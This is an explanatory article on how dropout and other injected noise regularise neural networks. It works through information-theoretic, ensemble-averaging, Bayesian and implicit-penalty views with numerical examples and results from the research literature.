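# Dropout and injected noise: how they regularise neural networks and limit the information in hidden layers

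## What dropout and injected noise do to a network, and what information means here

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of units at every step. It is one of a family of methods that inject random noise into a network's internal layers during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to help networks that do well on their training data but badly on new data. It often works, but researchers still disagree about why. Several proposed explanations draw on information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another.

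### Hidden layers, training and overfitting

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A layer therefore computes h = φ(Wh′ + b), where h′ is the vector of activations from the previous layer, W holds the weights and b the biases. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) use typical small networks that take 784 pixel values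 from an image of a handwritten digit, pass them through two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units each, and produce ten outputs, one per digit.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, working backwards from the output. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent.

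The goal of training is a low error on new data, which a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can usually model a limited training set almost perfectly with many different weight settings, almost all of which do worse on held-out data. This is overfitting, and the generalisation gap measures it as the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A network that mislabels 1% of its training images and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. A small gap does not make a network good, since one that mislabels 60% of both has no gap.

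Regularisation refers to techniques for reducing overfitting. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, deep networks can typically fit every training example, even with randomly assigned labels, and making them larger sometimes reduces the error on new data. The classical advice to use a simpler model therefore does not suit modern networks well.

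### Binary dropout, step by step

Let δ be the dropout probability, the chance that dropout sets a given unit to zero on a given training step. Suppose a hidden layer has four units with activations (2, 1, 4, 3) for one training example, and δ = 0.5.

The program first draws a mask, an independent random number for each unit that equals 0 with probability δ and 1 otherwise. Suppose the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the activations by the mask gives (2, 0, 4, 0). The program then multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−δ), which is 2 here, and passes (4, 0, 8, 0) to the next layer. A unit with activation h contributes h/(1−δ) with probability 1−δ and 0 otherwise, so the rescaling keeps its mean at h.

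Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 2, −1, 1) and no bias. Without dropout, its weighted sum would be 2 + 2 − 4 + 3 = 3. With this mask, the sum is 4 − 8 = −4. Backpropagation runs through the same thinned layer, and the slope for each weight is the slope of the loss with respect to the sum, multiplied by the activation that arrived through that weight. If the slope with respect to the sum is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights change by −0.05 × (4, 0, 8, 0) and become (0.8, 2, −1.4, 1). The two weights attached to dropped units do not change. In *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), each example in a batch has its own mask, and the update averages each weight's slope over the batch, counting zero for examples that did not use the weight.

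Pan and colleagues give a simple example of what dropout might do. Suppose one unit detects vertical lines and a neighbouring unit has come to depend on it to recognise the digit 1. Dropout sometimes removes the line detector, but the network must still get the digit right, so training pushes other units to detect vertical lines too.

At test time the noise is off. All four units keep their ordinary activations, nothing needs rescaling, and the sum in the example is 3 under the old weights. The original version put the correction in a different place. Hinton and colleagues left the survivors unscaled during training and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent, given suitable learning rates and initial weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes rescaling during training as what every framework's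 dropout layer actually does. (The letter p is a trap in this literature. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit, most later texts for the probability of dropping one.)

The test-time rule gives the exact mean of the weighted sum, but only approximates the mean after a nonlinearity. In the example, the sum under the original weights ranges from −8 to 14 over the 16 possible masks, and its mean is 3, the same as the noise-free sum. If the next unit applies a ReLU, its activation averages 4.125 over the masks, while the noise-free network gives 3. The two differ because averaging before a nonlinear function generally gives a different result from averaging after it. Whether the difference matters in a real network has to be tested by experiment.

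Some researchers leave the noise on at test time. Dive into Deep Learning's *Dropout* mentions some who treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of confidence. Pan and colleagues vary the dropout rate to find out how much damage a trained network can take.

### Gaussian dropout and additive noise

Zeros and ones are not the only option. Write f(X) for a unit's activation without noise when the input is X, Z for the noisy version, and N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The three common forms are:

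- Binary dropout: Z = f(X) · M, where M is 1/(1−δ) with probability 1−δ and 0 with probability δ.
- Gaussian dropout: Z = f(X) · G, where G follows N(1, σ²).
- Additive noise: Z = f(X) + E, where E follows N(0, σ²).

Binary and Gaussian dropout can give every unit the same mean and variance. In binary dropout, the mean of the multiplier M is (1−δ) · 1/(1−δ) = 1. The mean of M² is (1−δ) · 1/(1−δ)² = 1/(1−δ), so the variance of M is 1/(1−δ) − 1 = δ/(1−δ). With δ = 0.5, M is either 0 or 2, and its variance is 1. Gaussian dropout with σ² = 1 matches this, so an activation of h has mean h and variance h² under both. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) gives the same matching rule, σ² = δ/(1−δ), for any dropout rate.

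The distributions still differ in shape. Binary dropout turns an activation of 4 into either 0 or 8, while the matching Gaussian dropout can turn it into any value and changes its sign about 16% of the time. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, Gaussian dropout did slightly better on handwritten digits, with 0.95% error against 1.08% for binary dropout, and the two did about equally well on a set of small photographs.

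Unlike multiplicative noise, additive noise has a size that does not depend on the activation. With σ = 1, it is typically much larger than an activation of 0.1 but barely changes one of 50. In a ReLU network, doubling all of a layer's activations and halving the weights that follow leaves the noise-free output unchanged, but halves the additive noise relative to the activations. Training can therefore weaken additive noise by enlarging the activations. This does not work for multiplicative noise, which grows in proportion to them.

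Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, classify noise by whether it is additive or multiplicative and by whether its variance is constant or depends on the input. When the variance depends on the input, the network computes how much noise each example receives.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

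Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Four equally likely values give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for somebody who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

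Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, list two properties of mutual information that matter for neural networks: it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and reversible transformations do not change it. Rescaling or relabelling the activations therefore leaves it the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

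In a small example, a network receives one of four equally likely images. Images 1 and 2 show cats, and images 3 and 4 show dogs. The input X is the image, with an entropy of 2 bits, and the label Y is the animal, with an entropy of 1 bit. The hidden layer has a single unit whose activation equals the image's number. Under binary dropout with δ = 0.5, the representation Z is 0 half the time and otherwise twice the image's number (2, 4, 6 or 8). A nonzero value identifies the image, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty, while a zero leaves all 2 bits. So H(X|Z) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1 bit, and I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The same reasoning for the label gives I(Z;Y) = ½ bit. The other half bit, about which cat or dog image it was, is the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y), the information Z carries about the input beyond the label.

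Suppose a further layer computes T, which is 1 if Z exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only when the image is a dog and the unit survived, which happens a quarter of the time, so H(T) is 0.811 bits. T is always 0 for a cat and equally likely to be 0 or 1 for a dog, so H(T|X) is 0.5 bits. I(X;T) is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, down from 1 bit in Z.

No choice of T could have raised I(X;T) above 1 bit. By the data processing inequality, I(X;T) ≤ I(X;Z) whenever T depends on X only through Z, whether or not the extra processing adds randomness. The inequality also applies to labels. A network computes Z from the input without direct access to Y, so I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The inequality does not distinguish helpful losses of information from harmful ones. In the example, the threshold removed all of the superfluous half bit, but it also cut the information about the label from 0.5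 to 0.311 bits.

### A noisy layer as a channel

In information theory, a channel is a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. A layer with noise is a channel because, even with the weights fixed, feeding in the same image twice produces two different representations. With additive noise in that layer alone, the representations of an input x follow a normal distribution centred on f(x), equally wide in every direction. With Gaussian dropout, the distribution is wider along the units with larger activations. With binary dropout, the possible representations are a finite set of points, one for each pattern of surviving units.

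Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) use this picture to interpret mutual information in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. For a unit with additive noise, I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable through the noise. Eight equally likely groups that hardly overlap would give about 3 bits. Training can change I(X;Z) even when the noise level stays fixed, because it moves the centres of the noise clouds.

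By the data processing inequality, any limit on the information in a noisy layer also applies to every later layer, provided that no connection bypasses the noise. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, use this to show that if the information is finite at one noisy layer, it is finite at every later layer. Dropout noise is normally off at test time, so I(X;Z) computed with the noise on describes the network during training, not the one that classifies new data.

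### Three meanings of compression

Researchers use the word "compression" for three different things, which causes much confusion. Information compression is a low or falling I(X;Z). Geometric compression means that the activations of inputs from the same class lie close together compared with the distance between classes. In its extreme form, neural collapse, each class shrinks to a single point. Engineers usually mean making the network smaller, for instance by pruning, which removes units or weights so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Pan and colleagues describe dropout as a form of random pruning, but it removes units for only one pass at a time, so ordinary dropout training leaves the network as large as before.

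In the cats and dogs example, I(X;Z) doesn't determine how tightly the activations cluster. Dropout cut I(X;Z) to 1 bit but left the underlying activations at 1, 2, 3 and 4. A noise-free unit that sent both cats to 1 and both dogs to 4 would also have an I(X;Z) of 1 bit, but its clusters would be perfect and its one bit would be the label. A noise-free unit with activations of 1.00 and 1.01 for the cats and 4.00 and 4.01 for the dogs has tight clusters and still carries the full 2 bits.

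Adilova, Petzka and colleagues found the same split in a larger toy model. They drew class centres at random, scattered the encodings of individual inputs around them, and added noise, varying the scatter and the noise separately. The superfluous information was low when the noise was strong or the clusters were tight. Their measure of neural collapse showed compression only when the clusters were tight. A low I(X;Z) in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of clustering.

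### Four views of why noise helps

The textbook chapter on generalisation calls the theoretical basis for dropout's success "similarly mysterious" to that of older regularisers. The literature offers four views of it, and more than one could be true of the same network. On the averaging view, dropout trains a vast number of smaller networks that share their weights, and the test-time network approximates their combined prediction. On the penalty view, noise has on average the same effect as adding a term to the loss that discourages weights which make the output sensitive to small disturbances. On the information view, noise limits how much information a layer can carry about its input. This fits the aim of the information bottleneck, which is to keep a representation's information about the label and remove the rest. On the clustering view, training pulls inputs of the same class together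 whether or not noise is present, and the noise only makes that clustering measurable as a fall in information.

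## Dropout as training many smaller networks at once

Each dropout mask selects a smaller network, made of the surviving units and the weights between them. Srivastava and colleagues call these thinned networks. A network with n units that dropout can remove contains 2ⁿ of them. On the averaging view, dropout trains the thinned networks and combines them.

Bagging, a standard technique older than dropout, trains many models on different random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. The average usually predicts better than the individual models because their errors partly cancel, but training many large neural networks takes a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues presented dropout as an extreme form of bagging that needs much less computation, in which each model trains on a single example and shares its weights with all the others.

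One dropout network for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 800 units, which gives 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible masks, or about 10⁴⁸¹. Training made 3,000 passes over 60,000 images, so it drew at most 180 million masks. Almost all of the thinned networks were therefore never sampled, and were trained only through the weights they shared with those that were.

In ordinary training, a unit may become useful only in combination with several specific others, for instance by correcting their mistakes. Hinton and colleagues called this co-adaptation, and argued that such combinations fit the training set but fail on new data. When dropout removes half of the other units at random, a unit has to be useful in many different contexts. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to a theory of sexual reproduction in which shuffling favours genes that work well with many other genes.

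Averaging predictions can help without reducing co-adaptation, which concerns what each unit learns. An ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks gets only the benefit of averaging.

### The early experiments

The first results made dropout popular. All of the figures below are percentages of errors on test data.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.60 | about 1.10 | Hinton and colleagues |
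| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7 | 19.7 | Hinton and colleagues |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 48.6 | 42.4 | Hinton and colleagues |
| News articles, 50 topics (Reuters) | 31.05 | 29.62 | Hinton and colleagues |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.95 | 2.55 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 14.98 | 12.61 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 43.48 | 37.20 | Srivastava and colleagues |

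Some rows combine the effect of dropout with that of other changes. The 1.60% error for digits was the best published result for a standard network, and the dropout networks that beat it also had a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues later separated the two effects on a single architecture. A conventional penalty on large weights gave 1.62% error, the cap alone gave 1.35%, and the cap with dropout gave 1.05%, so dropout accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

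The gain also depended on the amount of data. With only 100 or 500 training digits, dropout did not help, since the network could overfit despite the noise. The gain grew with more data, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. Srivastava and colleagues also attribute the small improvement on news articles, where they had more than 200,000 training examples, to there being less overfitting to prevent. Dropout networks typically took two to three times as long to train.

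### When one pass equals an average

Running 2ⁿ networks at test time is impossible, so the averaging view depends on a single pass through the full network giving nearly the same answer as their average. In one case the two answers are exactly equal, if the average is a normalised geometric mean.

In a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the softmax turns the score s(y) for each label y into a probability, e^s(y) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all labels. Under mask m, the score is s(y, m). At δ = 0.5, the geometric mean of a label's probabilities is the 2ⁿ-th root of their product over all 2ⁿ masks. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this mean is e raised to the label's mean score, times a factor that is the same for every label. Dividing by the sum over labels removes this factor and leaves the softmax of the mean scores. With one hidden layer,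 the scores are weighted sums of the masked activations, so their means are the scores of the noise-free network.

In *Understanding Dropout*, Baldi and Sadowski proved the corresponding result for a single logistic unit, which outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a weighted sum s. The result holds at any dropout probability, with each mask weighted by its chance of occurring. They also report that constants are the only other functions with this property.

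Before normalisation, the geometric means add up to at most 1, so dividing by their sum cannot lower any of them. The full network's log probability for the correct label is therefore at least as high as the average log probability across the thinned networks. This guarantee compares the full network only with the thinned networks, not with a network trained without dropout.

The geometric mean can be far from the ordinary mean. In the earlier four-unit example, the weighted sum ranged from −8 to 14 over the 16 masks, with a mean of 3. A logistic output converts the noise-free sum, also 3, to a probability of 0.953, which is exactly the normalised geometric mean of the 16 masks' probabilities. Their ordinary mean is 0.617, which favours the same class but with much less confidence.

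Baldi and Sadowski estimate that the gap between the two is at most 2E(1−E)|1−2E|, where E is the ordinary average. Here the estimated limit is 0.11, but the true gap is 0.34, because the estimate leaves out the higher-order terms of an expansion, which matter when the masks change the output this much. The estimate was accurate in their simulation, where they passed a digit through a trained network with four hidden layers under 10,000 random masks.

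With more than one hidden layer, even the geometric mean is only approximate, because the later activations are no longer weighted sums of masked quantities. Cho (2013) notes in *Understanding Dropout* that the approximation gets worse as more nonlinear layers are added, and is better for activation functions that are close to linear, such as the ReLU.

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, checked this with ReLU networks small enough to run all 2²⁰ masks (about a million) for every test example. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units. On seven two-class tasks, with 50 trained networks each, they found no significant difference in error between the exact geometric mean and the single pass. Switching to the ordinary mean never changed the error by more than 0.75 percentage points. The single pass therefore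 works well for classification, but the four-unit example suggests more caution about reading its output as a level of confidence.

### Whether the averaging is what helps

Dropout may not owe its success to approximating an average well. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this with an ensemble that didn't share weights. They trained 360 networks separately to classify digits, each on its own resample of the data and with one fixed mask. Together, the networks had an error rate of 1.66%, against 1.06% for one dropout network of the same size. Sharing weights apparently provides a benefit that averaging alone does not. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ensemble, which had far fewer members than dropout's and used training settings chosen for dropout.

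Their other experiment kept the masks but changed the objective. In ordinary dropout, each update raises the probability that the current thinned network gives to the correct label. In their variant, called dropout boosting, each update still changed only the current thinned network's weights, but aimed to raise the probability that the whole ensemble gave to the correct label. Over 50 matched settings with the same noise, the variant did no better on average than training without dropout. Noise alone was therefore not enough, and the benefit seems to depend on each thinned network learning to predict the correct label by itself. This result follows from both of Hinton and colleagues' arguments, so the experiment does not decide between them.

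Gaussian dropout does not literally fit the view of dropout as averaging many thinned networks, because it rescales units at random and practically never removes one. It still did at least as well as binary dropout in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison. They point out that, among multipliers with the same mean and variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and the binary one the lowest, and both work. The averaging view can include Gaussian dropout if the collection is a continuous family of networks with different weights, which is roughly how a Bayesian would describe it.

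### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. This distribution, the posterior, gives more probability to settings that fit the data and agree with prior assumptions, and the network averages its predictions over it. Dropout resembles this but takes less computation. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each mask amounts to a random draw of the weights.

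Gal and Ghahramani gave the resemblance a formal basis in 2016 by interpreting dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a layered Bayesian model that puts probabilities on functions directly (as summarised in Helmbold and Long, 2016, *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*). In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma and colleagues related Gaussian dropout to variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family.

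Unlike plain averaging, this reading gives a reason to leave the noise on at test time and treat the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It also lets the noise level be learned during training, as in variational dropout, instead of chosen by hand.

Srivastava and colleagues note that dropout weights its models without regard to how well each fits the data, whereas a Bayesian network takes the fit into account, which they call "the more correct approach". On a small genetics data set, they scored predictions in bits, with higher scores being better. A standard network scored 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623. Dropout closed about two thirds of the gap between the standard and Bayesian networks, and it is much faster to train than a Bayesian network. But because δ is fixed in advance, the noise on the units is as strong after a million examples as after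 a hundred, while a posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. The spread of a dropout network's predictions is therefore not necessarily a reliable error bar.

### Do the thinned networks work by themselves?

Almost no thinned network ever receives its own update, but Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, proved that, under strong assumptions, the thinned networks drawn during training perform well on new data. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify data into two classes and train on a fresh example at each of T steps. Averaged over the steps, the full network's expected error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. With high probability, the error of the thinned networks drawn during training shrinks at about the same rate.

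The proof assumes that the network is so wide that its weights hardly move from their random starting values. It also assumes that the initial features separate the two classes by a margin γ. The required width grows at least as fast as 1/γ⁶. For γ = 0.1, the proof requires more than 2.4 billion hidden units.

The bound is also the same for every dropout probability that the margin assumption allows, including zero. The theorem therefore shows that thinned networks can generalise, but not that dropout improves generalisation.

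Their experiment went beyond the theorem. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with δ = 0.8 in the top hidden layer, then drew 100 new masks at random and tested those thinned networks. With about a fifth of the layer's units, the thinned networks came close to the full network's accuracy when the layer was wide, but lagged behind when it was narrow. The wide-layer result supports the assumption that weight sharing makes thinned networks work well even if they were never sampled during training. It also limits how much averaging can explain in very wide layers, since the average is barely more accurate than the individual networks.

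### A network simple enough to solve

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, took a different route and chose a model whose training they could describe with exact equations. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, learns to imitate it. The input x has N independent, normally distributed coordinates. The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors w*₁, …, w*_M, and the label is

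y = Σₘ g(w*ₘ · x/√N) + σζ,

where g is an S-shaped function and σζ is normal label noise with standard deviation σ. The student has K hidden units of the same form, and dropout silences each with probability δ. All second-layer weights stay at 1. Every step uses a new example, and the test-time output is multiplied by 1−δ.

The student has K × N trainable weights, but its error on new data depends on only a few overlaps:

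- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ/N, between two student units (or a unit and itself);
- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · w*ₙ/N, between a student unit and a teacher unit.

When N is very large, the randomness in these overlaps averages out, and they follow ordinary differential equations in training time, defined as the number of steps divided by N. Simulations with N = 50,000 agreed closely with the equations.

The simplest case has two student units and one teacher unit. Each student vector splits into a part along the teacher, which is signal, and a perpendicular part w̃ᵢ that the unit has picked up from noise. The correlation between the two noise parts, measured relative to the full length of the weight vectors, is

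ρ = (Q₁₂ − R₁₁R₂₁)/√(Q₁₁Q₂₂).

This matters because the student adds up its units. The sum of two equally large noise parts has twice the squared length of one part if they are uncorrelated, and four times if they are identical.

With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.32, dropout lowered ρ substantially. It also left each unit less well aligned with the teacher, because each unit received fewer updates, but the error on new data still fell.

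The early-training equations explain the drop in ρ. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and so from the same label errors. With dropout, an example updates a given unit with probability 1−δ and both units with probability (1−δ)². If the weights start at zero, Q₁₁ grows in proportion to 1−δ and Q₁₂ in proportion to (1−δ)². To leading order, ρ therefore equals 1−δ, which is 1 without dropout and 0.68 at δ = 0.32.

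The same equations show why noisier labels call for more dropout. Write r for 1−δ and η for the learning rate. Early in training, the change in error is proportional to

η(M/3 + σ²)[r³ + (K−1)r⁴] − Mr².

The last term is the gain from learning the teacher. The r³ term is the harm from each unit's own noise, and the r⁴ term is the harm from noise that units share. Lowering r shrinks the harm faster than the gain, so the best r falls as σ² grows. For K = 2, M = 1 and η = 1, the best δ is about 0.09 with no label noise, 0.23 at σ = 0.3 and 0.66 at σ = 1.

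However, if the learning rate can also be tuned, the best choice early in training is a suitable learning rate with no dropout, because taking smaller steps can have the same effect as dropout at that stage.

Dropout can do damage later in training. At first, each student unit resembles all of the teacher's units equally. Normally the student units then specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco found that, with K = M and a small learning rate, too high a δ permanently prevents this specialisation. Whether that hurts performance depends on the label noise, σ. In runs with two student units and one teacher unit, little or no dropout was best at σ = 0.1. At σ = 1, a student with δ = 0.3 that never specialised did better than one with δ = 0.04 that did.

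A natural response is to change δ during training. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, computed the best schedule for the two-unit student. The best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the units are quickly aligning with the teacher, then raises δ gradually. With noisier labels, δ starts rising sooner and rises more steeply.

### Co-adaptation was named before anybody measured it

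The original evidence for co-adaptation was visual. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The two networks had similar reconstruction errors, but individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network with dropout and did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation and that this is "probably the main reason" it lowers generalisation error. But they did not measure co-adaptation, and a unit that looks like a stroke detector may still depend on its neighbours.

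Later results are mixed on whether dropout prevents co-adaptation. In simulations for *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, dropout spread weight across redundant hidden units instead of leaving it on single ones, and the weights of redundant units reached a correlation of 0.99. But Helmbold and Long proved that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs. A negative weight subtracts something that other weights have added, so dropout arguably causes co-adaptation in this case.

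Mori and Mignacco's ρ partly addresses the objection, because it has an exact definition, it can be computed separately from the error, and the equations show why dropout lowers it. But I don't think it measures the co-adaptation described in the 2012 paper, where units correct one another's mistakes. The harmful units in the 2025 model make the same mistakes as each other. Dropout may well reduce both effects, but showing that it reduces these shared mistakes is not evidence about its effect on co-adaptation in the 2012 sense.

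The model also leaves out the problem dropout was introduced to solve, in which a large network fits a small training set almost perfectly. Its student trains on each example only once, which is closer to language-model pretraining than to 3,000 passes over the same digits. Mori and Mignacco list training on repeated examples as future work.

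## Noise as a hidden penalty on the loss

Averaging a noisy loss over the noise usually gives a higher value than the loss of the noise-free network. On the penalty view, this difference is what regularises the network:

penalty = (average loss with noise) − (loss without noise).

For dropout, the first term is the average loss of the thinned networks, so the averaging view and the penalty view start from the same training objective. In simple models, the penalty has an explicit formula that shows which weights the noise penalises.

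### Small noise on the input

The oldest result concerns noise on the inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed a network with additive input noise ξ that has mean 0 and variance σ² in every coordinate, independently. Write f(x) for the output and (f(x) − y)² for the loss. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σⱼ ξⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ ξⱼξₖ ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ.

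The next step is to put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ average to zero. The product ξⱼξₖ averages to σ² when j = k and to zero otherwise. To second order, the average loss is

(f(x) − y)² + σ² Σⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ)² + σ² (f(x) − y) Σⱼ ∂²f/∂xⱼ².

The middle term penalises steep slopes, so it favours outputs that change little when the input changes a little. The last term depends on curvature and can be negative. For example, if f(x) = x², x = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the slope term is 0.04. The curvature term is zero if the label is 1, but if the label is 4, it is −0.06, which outweighs the slope term, so the noise lowers the average loss.

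Bishop showed that the curvature term hardly matters at the end of training. Examples with nearly the same input can have different labels, and the squared loss is lowest when the output equals their mean. With small noise, the best output differs from this mean by order σ². Averaged over the labels, f(x) − y is therefore of order σ², which makes the curvature term of order σ⁴. Individual errors can still be large if they cancel on average at each input. The argument holds only if the noise is small, there is plenty of data and the network is flexible enough to output the mean label. It does not apply early in training, when the output is still far from that mean.

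### Linear regression with dropout

For linear regression with dropout on the inputs, the penalty is exact and needs no expansion. The output is f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Dropout multiplies each xⱼ by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance δ/(1−δ). The noisy output therefore has mean f(x) and variance δ/(1−δ) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ². The average squared distance between a random number and a fixed label equals the squared distance from its mean to the label, plus its variance. Adding up the examples i gives

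Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + δ/(1−δ) · Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ².

For an example with x = (1, 2), w = (0.5, 0.25) and δ = 0.5, each feature contributes 0.5 to the output, which is 1 without noise. The factor δ/(1−δ) is 1, so the penalty is 0.5² · 1² + 0.25² · 2² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the label is 1, the error without noise is zero. The four possible dropout masks give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5, which equals the penalty.

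Additive noise in the same model gives a penalty of σ² Σⱼ wⱼ² per example, which is the standard ridge regression penalty. The dropout penalty also multiplies each squared weight by the sum of squares of its feature, so it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Switching a length from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature by 100 and divides the weight by 100, which leaves the dropout penalty unchanged but changes the ridge penalty.

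The dropout penalty also grows with the data, since every new example adds to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ². Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024) give the minimiser in closed form in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*. For orthogonal features, this implies that each test-time weight is 1−δ times its ordinary least-squares value. Dropout with δ = 0.5 therefore halves the weights, regardless of the number of training examples.

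### Why rare features escape the penalty

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended the analysis to logistic regression, which predicts the label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eˢ) − ys, where y is the true label, 0 or 1. Dropout does not change the average of ys, so the penalty comes entirely from log(1 + eˢ) and does not depend on the label. This function curves upwards everywhere, so the noise cannot lower its average, and the penalty is never negative.

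The penalty does not involve labels, so unlabelled data can help to estimate it. Wager and colleagues used unlabelled data in this way to improve on the best published results for classifying film reviews. The penalty's independence from labels also means that, for this type of model, switching the noise off at test time gives the same predictions as averaging the loss over the noise.

The average of log(1 + eˢ) has no simple formula, but to second order the penalty is half the function's second derivative, p(1−p), times the variance of s:

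½ · δ/(1−δ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ².

An example adds nothing to the penalty on a weight if that weight's feature is zero. It adds little if the model is confident, because the penalty scales with p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.95.

Suppose one word appears in all of 100 reviews and another in only 4. The model's predictions are confident (p = 0.95) for those 4 reviews and uncertain (p = 0.5) for the other 96. If a feature equals 1 when its word is present, the common word's squared weight has a multiplier of 96 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0475 ≈ 24.2, and the rare word's has a multiplier of 4 × 0.0475 = 0.19. Part of this difference comes from scale. Setting the rare feature to 5 when its word is present gives both features the same sum of squares and raises the rare word's multiplier to 4.75. That is about a fifth of the common word's multiplier, whereas a ridge penalty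 would give both squared weights the same multiplier.

Wager and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. On test examples with at least one active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a tuned ridge penalty. Over all test examples, accuracy fell to 55% and 53%, because most examples contained no signal.

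Wager and colleagues note that a rare feature gets this reduced penalty only if it is also "positively co-adapted" with other features, so that the model makes confident predictions whenever the rare feature is active. This is in some tension with the idea that dropout works by breaking up co-adaptation.

### One hidden layer and the nuclear norm

The argument for linear regression also works for dropout on a hidden layer, if the loss is squared and the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Let hⱼ(x) be the activation of hidden unit j and uⱼ its outgoing weight. The penalty is

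δ/(1−δ) · Σⱼ uⱼ² Σᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ)².

This form of the penalty is exact even for ReLU units, because dropout acts after the nonlinearity. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) credits it to Arora and coauthors. Unlike the features in linear regression, the activations hⱼ depend on trained weights, so training can reduce the penalty by changing either the layer that produces them or the layer that receives them.

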